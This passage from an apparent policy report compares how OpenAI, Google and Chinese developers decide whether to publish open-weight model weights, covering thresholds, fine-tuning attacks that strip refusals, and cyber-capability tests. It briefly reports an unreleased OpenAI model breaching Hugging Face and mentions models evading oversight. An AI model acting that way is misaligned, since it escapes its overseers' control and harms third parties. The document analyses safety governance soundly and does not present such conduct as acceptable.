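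OpenAI's test simulated an attacker much stronger than most real ones. Few groups have millions of dollars, an advanced reinforcement learning system and access to specialists in biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also tried several cheaper ways to raise the scores, such as letting many copies of the model vote on an answer, and none helped much. The evidence that gpt-oss stayed below High is therefore fairly good for attackers in August 2025, but weaker for later attackers with better methods. OpenAI's framework includes plans to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but a reassessment could no longer lead OpenAI to withdraw gpt-oss.

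The choice of o3 as the comparison model is harder to defend. On 17 July 2025, during the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent would have been the most informative, because it would have shown how far the fine-tuned model was from the nearest system treated as High. Wallace and colleagues mention the High rating and say that it made the biology tests especially important, but they do not include ChatGPT Agent in their biology comparisons.

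That leaves readers unsure how much margin OpenAI had. An earlier version of the framework might have helped, because it also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a forum critique, argues that these levels were useful for comparing models even though they triggered no action. Under the 2025 version, a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it, although the difference between them matters more when a release is permanent.

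OpenAI was also more cautious about the closed product than about the open one. It chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, even though it could have adjusted the safeguards later. For gpt-oss, where a mistake would be permanent, it accepted test results that put the model below High but close to o3. A consistent policy would require a wider margin before publishing weights. OpenAI could reply that it provided this margin by testing gpt-oss after an attack that involved extensive extra training, whereas it normally tests closed models with refusals removed but without that much extra training.

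### A baseline that moved during the tests

Özcan and colleagues' complaint about a "moving target" applies to the frontier question, as OpenAI's own account shows. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after other companies released them partway through the test. It concluded that open models had advanced so far that gpt-oss would not significantly extend what they could do.

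SecureBio finished its assessment before the new models came out and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek's model. This outside evidence suggested that gpt-oss would advance the frontier at least a little. But the finding that others had caught up rests on OpenAI's internal comparisons. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss on its original date, it would have had a weaker case for the same conclusion.

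OpenAI has a good defense of its comparison between gpt-oss and other open models, because the comparison made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss but did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. It also assessed absolute capability, so a high baseline could not by itself have justified the release.

The two documents nonetheless differ in tone. In the model card, OpenAI answers the frontier question with a plain no. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, write that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which fits the TroubleshootingBench results better. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases could raise open models to High or Critical without any one release being a large step. Özcan and colleagues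 raise the same objection.

### Would OpenAI have to withhold a High model?

Parts of the gpt-oss test follow from standing rules. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of how to adapt tests "if the weights will be released", and OpenAI says in the model card that it has long favored such testing. The question about the frontier of open models and the simulated attacker's budget were specific to this release. So was the invitation to outside reviewers, since the framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only where OpenAI deems it warranted and feasible.

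The framework contains no sentence saying that OpenAI will keep the weights of a High model private. It mentions releasing weights three times, in passages about how to test a model, which launches the framework covers, and what kinds of access users may have. But a strong case for withholding follows from its general rules:

1. Releasing weights counts as a deployment. The framework lists it as an example of a change in deployment conditions that can require a new assessment. The Seoul commitments leave this point unclear.
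2. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the requirements at each level "specific operational commitments", so they are more than aspirations.
3. The framework describes three ways to show that safeguards against misuse are good enough. The model resists attempts to extract help, OpenAI monitors its use, or only trusted people can use it. OpenAI cannot monitor a downloaded model or choose its users, and its own study reduced refusals to almost nothing.
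4. High models also need strict limits on who can access them, as part of the security controls. Anyone can access a model that is free to download.

On a straightforward reading, OpenAI could not publish a model that was High in biology or cybersecurity. A model that was High only in self-improvement would not need safeguards against misuse, but it would still need security controls that conflict with publication.

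OpenAI could avoid this conclusion in several ways. It could claim that filtered training data makes a model resistant enough, although the evidence from gpt-oss would not support that claim. It could give the weights only to vetted organisations. The framework seems to cover this option, since it lists "releasing weights" among the kinds of access that may vary by user. Under a separate clause, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The chief executive can also accept residual risk, and the framework does not define how much is acceptable.

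OpenAI's promise is therefore real but indirect. Meta's 2025 framework had the words "do not release" beside the high risk level, and employees or journalists could quote them. To make the same point from OpenAI's framework, they would have to work through the four steps above, and OpenAI could dispute the third step by pointing to a new safeguard.

### A successor to gpt-oss

This question was hypothetical for gpt-oss, but it would be pressing for any much stronger open model. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss already performed about as well as o3 in biology, and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High, was in public use before gpt-oss came out. A next-generation open model would probably reach High once someone fine-tuned it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop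 users from training a model for certain tasks.

Comparing a model with other open models would not solve the problem. If OpenAI built a successor that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a Chinese open model could already do the same, the answer to the frontier question would again be no. But the biology threshold is relative to the tools available in 2021, so the successor would still count as High and need safeguards that work after release. Only the clause about rivals' releases could lower that requirement, and only if its own conditions were met.

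OpenAI could keep a successor deliberately weak in biology, publish only models well behind its best, or offer the stronger ones as a service. It has taken the last option with its recent models. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, none of which is listed as open-weight. This is weak evidence about the framework, since OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep its main products closed. Even when it released gpt-oss, it kept "its most valuable IP under wraps", in the words of Goldman's headline.

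The rules may also have changed by the time OpenAI publishes another open model. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement followed a breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical level in cybersecurity.

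The safeguards that OpenAI has strengthened since then mostly depend on OpenAI running the model itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes tighter limits on what models can access and a system that looks for suspicious activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, likewise presents sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as layers of defence, but none of these measures would protect a model on someone else's computer.

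OpenAI could rewrite its framework to state a rule for open weights directly. It could also weaken the current rule without mentioning weights. If OpenAI replaced the 2021 baseline with "existing tools", or stopped listing the release of weights among covered deployments, it would remove one of the main reasons for withholding a High model.

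## Google's release rules for Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, built with research and technology from Gemini, Google's family of closed models. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times by August 2026.

Google's safety framework contains no promise to withhold Gemma's weights above a risk threshold. The closest statement is in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which says that Google will share models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Google sets this condition on its own decision without specifying a threshold, test or decision-maker. Readers have to infer any stronger rule from the framework, which mentions open release mainly to make an exception for it.

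### Critical capability levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. It is the fourth version since May 2024. The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Google sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

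| Risk | Critical capability level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause such harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing such harm | 2+ |
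| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

For the three misuse risks, Google measures additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release cannot move a model back below the level. OpenAI's 2021 baseline in biology has the same effect. But Google doesn't say how much harm is "severe", whereas OpenAI gives figures for deaths and economic losses.

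Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some small releases to trusted testers. It uses early warning evaluations, which are tests aimed at specific threat scenarios. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model crosses that level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of mitigations, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. The framework gives no test scores for these thresholds.

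Version 3.1 added two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers models that might evade oversight well enough to undermine human control.

Google considers a model that reaches none of these levels acceptable to deploy. For a model that reaches a misuse level, it sets two conditions:

- **Deployment:** before external release, mitigations must bring the residual risk to an acceptable level.
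- **Security:** Google must protect the weights against theft and tampering, either at the recommended level or at another level it judges adequate.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, an argument that the severe risks are now acceptable, which colleagues or outsiders could assess. The "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, approves the release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

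### Securing weights and publishing them

The recommended security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google's level 2+ aims to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google says that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the model's critical capabilities.

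Google DeepMind's reasoning about security would, on its own, rule out publishing a model at the CBRN level. It warns that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging", and publication would give the same weights to far more people. Google says it doesn't recommend security above level 2+ for these models because the people who would gain the most help from one have limited resources and probably couldn't steal it, but those people could download the weights if Google published them.

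The framework, however, allows Google to treat security as adequate if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The phrase appears four times and applies even to a model that could automate AI research. Google would need some exception to publish a model at one of these levels, since it cannot secure weights that it gives away. But Google does not explain how it would weigh the benefits. The framework also requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks, while the Gemma 4 report includes the word "significantly".

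The exception applies only to the security condition. If a future Gemma model reached the CBRN level and Google decided that the benefits of publishing it outweighed the risks, Google would still have to meet the deployment condition, which has no exception for open weights. The framework defines external deployment as release to entities outside Google, so publishing weights counts.

Google's suggested safeguards for deployment are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, rewards for reporting flaws, and fixes for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Only safety training stays with a downloaded model, and an attacker can undo it. Google could not publish this model if it judged the safeguards by their effectiveness alone, but it can also consider other factors, including what other public models can do. The framework also does not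 define "acceptable".

It is therefore reasonable to infer that Google has a rule against publishing a model at a misuse level. A similar inference is stronger for OpenAI, because its security requirements for a High model conflict with publication and its framework does not exempt open releases from them.

### Whether the framework covers Gemma

These conditions apply to frontier models, and Gemma models probably do not qualify. Google DeepMind defines a frontier model partly by whether its reasoning and ability to act independently "near or exceed those of other Google models". Gemma models are therefore compared with Gemini, and the framework does not cover one that is far enough behind, even if it is dangerous.

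The Seoul commitments, which Google signed, have a similar gap. Google says it "may" check whether models behind the frontier need a full assessment. Such a check could catch a dangerous Gemma model, but Google does not promise to do one.

In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google links Gemma to the framework, saying that it balances development speed with "targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. The report doesn't say whether Google classed Gemma 4 as a frontier model or compared it with any critical capability level. The statement would be true if Google had tested Gemma 4 and found it below every level, or if Google had decided that the framework required no tests.

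### What Google reported about each generation

Google was most candid about the irreversibility of release in its first report, *Gemma* (2024), by Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues. It wrote that its emphasis on safety "stems from the irreversible nature of this release" and acknowledged that it could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the model. It also noted that there was not yet an established way to evaluate the harms of open models.

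Google published the first Gemma models because people already had access to larger systems. It expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" and was confident that the benefits outweighed the risks. Google's report on the models gave safety scores for toxicity, social bias and truthfulness, and the company separately checked whether the models repeated personal data from their training. Google wrote that, as capabilities advanced, it "may explore" longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access.

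Google repeated the argument in *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), but compared its models specifically with larger open models. This comparison is better because an attacker can modify another open model but not a closed service. It is still an argument from marginal risk, with the same moving baseline as OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* dates from July 2026, about three months after Google published the first Gemma 4 models. It contains neither the claim of a negligible effect nor any mention of irreversibility. Google says instead that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The evaluations it describes check for content that its policies prohibit:

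- child sexual abuse material
- dangerous content, such as instructions for causing real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech and harassment

Google reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size and major improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. It reports no adversarial fine-tuning and no results for CBRN weapons, hacking or the framework's other risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for the largest version, describes the same content tests. Google may also have run Gemini's dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4, but neither document includes results from them.

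Google ran its content tests without external safety filters, which is appropriate for open weights. But the models still had their safety training, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with its refusals removed. An attacker would not need to remove Gemma 4's refusals, since Google also publishes pre-trained versions, which have not had the later training in which models learn to refuse.

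Google could have reduced the risk from those versions by filtering their training data. It removed child sexual abuse material and some personal information, and filtered more generally for quality and safety, but it does not mention removing material on dual-use biology, which *Deep Ignorance* did remove.

Tests after fine-tuning matter because specialists can get more out of Gemma 4 than tests of the original model would show. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that MedGemma 2, a medical model based on Gemma 4, improved on Gemma 4 in several tests of clinical tasks. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes another model based on Gemma 4, which predicts how cells respond to drugs. Neither model is evidence that Gemma 4 could help someone make a weapon.

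Google doesn't seem to have announced that it withheld or delayed a Gemma model because the risks outweighed the benefits. Without such a case or a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead Google to withhold or delay one.

### Rules for people who use Gemma

Google has also set rules for users, which are separate from its rules about release. Mynet's *Google, yeni Gemma 4 modellerini duyurdu* notes that Google published earlier Gemma models under its own licence. The terms of use barred anything that broke Google's prohibited-use policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, for a model that checks images for unsafe content, also states that Gemma-family models are subject to these policies.

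Such a policy gives Google grounds to act against a company that misuses Gemma, but it does little to stop an anonymous person running a downloaded copy. It also doesn't limit which models Google may publish. Google could ban users from building biological weapons with Gemma and still release a model that was good at helping with them.

Google published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the model for. In a company blog quoted by Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, Farabet and Lacombe wrote that Google was responding to feedback and wanted developers to work "without restrictive barriers". The change probably reduces safety only slightly, because *Gemma* had already acknowledged that the terms of use could not prevent malicious fine-tuning. But Google can no longer count licence restrictions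 as a mitigation when it weighs the benefits and risks of a model released under Apache 2.0.

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, states that the model undergoes the same infrastructure security protocols as Google's proprietary models. This also has little bearing on misuse, because the protocols can assure a business that nobody tampered with the model before release but do not prevent anyone from modifying it afterwards.

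### Whether small size can replace a threshold

Gemma models are small compared with leading open models. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Google could argue that publishing only small models keeps dangerous abilities out of its open releases without a formal threshold.

Google's report, model card and product page compare Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 and models from other companies, but not with Gemini. The report does include scores from Arena, a ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers. In June 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508 and Gemma 4 31B scored 1451. No Gemini model in the ranking could therefore have been more than 57 points ahead of Gemma. Under the Elo formula that Arena uses, the share of comparisons that Gemma would win against a model 57 points ahead is

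1 / (1 + 10^(57/400)) ≈ 0.42

or about 42 per cent. That is a modest gap, but Arena measures which answers people prefer. The gap could be much larger in laboratory troubleshooting or hacking, which matter more for the critical capability levels.

Size has also been a poor guide to capability across generations.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
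| Competitive coding problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Difficult command-line tasks (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% |

Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B but scored about twice as high on the science questions. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, matched Gemma 3 27B on those questions with about a tenth of the parameters, by Google's count. Part of the improvement comes from letting Gemma 4 reason at length before answering, a feature attackers can use too. A size limit that kept dangerous abilities out of Gemma in 2025 might therefore not do so a few years later. Google sets no such limit in the framework or the Gemma 4 report.

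Small models are also easier to misuse in some ways. A compressed version of Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes of memory for its weights, so it can run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Smaller models also take less computing power to fine-tune.

Keeping Gemma much less capable than Gemini can still provide some protection. If Google tested Gemini thoroughly and found it far below a critical level, a much weaker Gemma would probably be below that level too. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model. But this reasoning fails once Gemini reaches the critical level, and fine-tuning could make Gemma as capable as Gemini in a narrow subject. To rely on it, Google would need to publish Gemini's results alongside those of a Gemma model that it had fine-tuned as an attacker would.

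## Chinese developers of open-weight models

Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. Three of these companies signed the Seoul commitments. The same three and at least two others signed a similar Chinese pledge, which has no clause on withholding a model. Outside assessments found no published safety framework at any of the five. Z.ai nevertheless held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

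### What each company signed

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Signed May 2024 | Signed December 2024 | None by September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed December 2024 | None by September 2026 |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed December 2024 | None by September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Signed December 2024 | None by June 2026 |
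| Alibaba | Not a signatory | Signed December 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Not a signatory | Not among the first signatories | Outside both assessments |
| Xiaomi | Not a signatory | Not among the first signatories | Outside both assessments |

The last column is based on Zhu for the three Seoul signatories and on the Future of Life Institute for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot and Xiaomi were not among the first signatories of either joint promise, so any pledge from them would have to be in their own documents.

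By September 2026, the three Seoul signatories were more than 18 months late with their thresholds, although MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the deadline. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

DeepSeek and Alibaba never committed to withholding models above risk thresholds. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

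The companies' testing record is also thin. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious risks entirely to government guidance. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the models that Chinese companies released that summer. Özcan and colleagues similarly complained that in 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable tests.

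### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Besides the five in the table, they included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and two state-owned telecoms groups. (The English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a search for the familiar names misses both.)

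The six commitments are to set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure infrastructure, be open about what models can and cannot do, and do safety research. The first comes closest to a rule on open weights. It commits companies to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

A risk baseline probably means a limit on acceptable risk, much like a threshold in the Seoul text. But the signatories don't promise any specific action when a model exceeds it. A company could find that its new model was well past its baseline, add a warning to the documentation and publish the weights without clearly breaking any of the six commitments. The company decides which measures are "appropriate", though others might argue that withholding the weights is sometimes the only one.

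The testing commitment differs in focus from the frameworks of Meta, OpenAI and Google. For large models, it prioritizes reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. The main difference he identifies is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model crosses one. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text explicitly addresses open-source projects.

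The Chinese pledge may matter more than its wording suggests. China's industry ministry guides the alliance and oversees the think tank that announced the commitments, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). According to Singer, recommendations and a voluntary pledge from the alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This pledge could also lead to regulations, but regulators would themselves have to add the rule on withholding models.

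In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, launched a new version titled *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, with CAICT again in charge. It differed little from the previous version. AI Frontiers found slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, and noted that DeepSeek was absent. Accounts conflict on whether this version was meant for companies to sign, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it changed its mind.

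### The Shanghai framework and state guidance

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further than the companies. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory released results from its own risk tests alongside the framework. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. Under the framework, a developer should suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line.

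This is the closest Chinese counterpart to the Seoul promise to withhold a model. It shows that Chinese researchers are willing to write such a rule, but it does not bind companies that have not adopted it.

China's state guidance on open models identifies risks but sets no limit on release. In September 2025, the country's main AI standards body issued the second version of its AI safety framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the framework as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists small open-source models, which made AI easier to use, among the developments that prompted the revision. A third version followed in September 2026.

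CAICT launched an initiative specifically on open models in July 2025 with the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and others. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists its four principles as safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and international collaboration. None of these principles covers when a developer should withhold a model.

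China requires developers of public chatbots and image generators to register with the government, and 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes registration tests that cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, but not help with weapons. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, a state tester, added more severe, frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. An earlier issue reported that a state-affiliated think tank had found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

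President Xi Jinping endorsed both openness and control in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disputes many observers' reading of his call to "encourage open source and openness" as a guarantee for open-weight models. The phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed, and Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. He also warned about loss of control, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies as his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically.

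Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. He expects them to intervene only when security risks that nobody can mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Officials may also expect problems to appear first in the more advanced American models, which would give them time to react.

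If Webster is right, the Chinese state has something like a conditional rule on open weights but has not written it down. Developers cannot test a model against an unwritten rule, and outsiders cannot tell how close a model came to breaking it. New export controls on AI in October 2026 do not seem to have settled the matter, and Concordia AI summed them up as "not the end of open weight".

### How far behind the frontier

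The importance of a missing threshold depends on what the models can do. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It found a larger gap on some other tests than on its narrow cyber tasks. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

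Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had similar results. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model helped develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. It seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, though CAISI noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

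Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July. CAISI and the British institute tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test of exploit development, and a simulated attack on a company's network.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 32% | GLM-5.2: 24% |
| Running code of the attacker's choice through flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 0 of 41 tasks | Strongest comparison models: 20 of 41 on average |
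| Attack on a simulated corporate network with 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Strongest US models: step 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin, particularly on the hardest exploits. But its average scores don't reflect its best attempts, which matter because a real attacker can try more than once. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a simulated attack. The estimate of the gap is also rough, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

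The comparison also understates Kimi K3's value to a criminal. The institutes tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks "without pushback". Someone without special access to an American model might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is weaker.

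Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after these tests. Outsiders therefore had time to examine the model before the weights were public, although it is unclear whether Moonshot waited for that reason. In late October, Concordia AI ran the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Any new restriction would not have affected the copies of Kimi K3 already published.

A model a few months behind the best may also fall outside the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. Z.ai could argue that GLM-5.2 was exempt because it only matched the best models of the previous winter.

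That is a reason to judge these models by what they can do, as the American security think tank CNAS recommends in its assessment of seven Chinese developers (CNAS, 2026). Six months is a short time for a hospital to improve its defences.

### Why they publish, and what Alibaba kept back

Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish their weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If Moonshot publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. Webster adds that limited access to advanced chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users and train the next model at the same time. He also says DeepSeek's success showed how much attention an open release can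 attract from investors and engineers.

DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and it intends to keep publishing weights. Chinese AI companies generally earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on customers abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai advertising GLM-5.2 to these customers as "Pure Open", with no regional limits.

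Because of these motives, a start-up has more to lose than Google or Meta from promising to withhold weights. Google could withhold a Gemma model and still sell access to Gemini on its own servers, whereas Moonshot, if it withheld a Kimi model, would lose users it could not serve itself.

Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has been more willing to keep its best models closed. In 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API. Qwen 3.7 was closed too, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models and asked outside companies that host them for a share of the revenue.

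Webster thinks Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6 for business reasons, since a cloud provider gains when customers come to it for a model and then buy other services. Alibaba's later decision to release a newer model openly fits his explanation, because a newer model would normally be more dangerous. We can therefore learn little from Alibaba's closed models about what it would do with a model it considered too risky to publish.

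### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

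Z.ai's own tests made the concern credible. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it came third, behind those two. Z.ai also reported in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. If that held for the government institutes' version of ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, GLM-5.3 would score above 48 per cent, well ahead of Kimi K3. The two sets of tests may differ, so this is only an indication.

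Z.ai described the ability in the model card as "emergent" and wrote that it "developed faster than we expected". The speed may have been a surprise, but the improvement itself was not, because Z.ai had, according to Axios, specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai could have limited the risk by doing less of this training.

Z.ai had reasons to want its model to have cyber ability. It presented the model as a "shield" for defenders, reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. A model that refuses less is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

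After the delay, Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with such hacking skills. His concern about the risk was reasonable, though OpenAI competes with Z.ai for customers.

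Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes postpone an open release for safety reasons. It was not a conditional commitment, because Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Z.ai also had no published threshold to compare the results with, so outsiders could not tell which findings would have led it to extend the delay or cancel the release. OpenAI left the length of its 2025 delay open, but it also did not name a result that would have stopped it from releasing gpt-oss.

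The value of the two weeks depends on how the security partners used them. Attackers can no longer exploit flaws that the partners found and fixed before the release. The stronger controls are much less useful, since Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once its weights were public.

Permanently withholding GLM-5.3 would still have left part of the risk in place. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. Another group with enough skill, data and computing power could try to repeat that training. In effect, Z.ai had carried out on its own published model the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI simulated before releasing gpt-oss, and it announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2.

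## Mistral and other European developers

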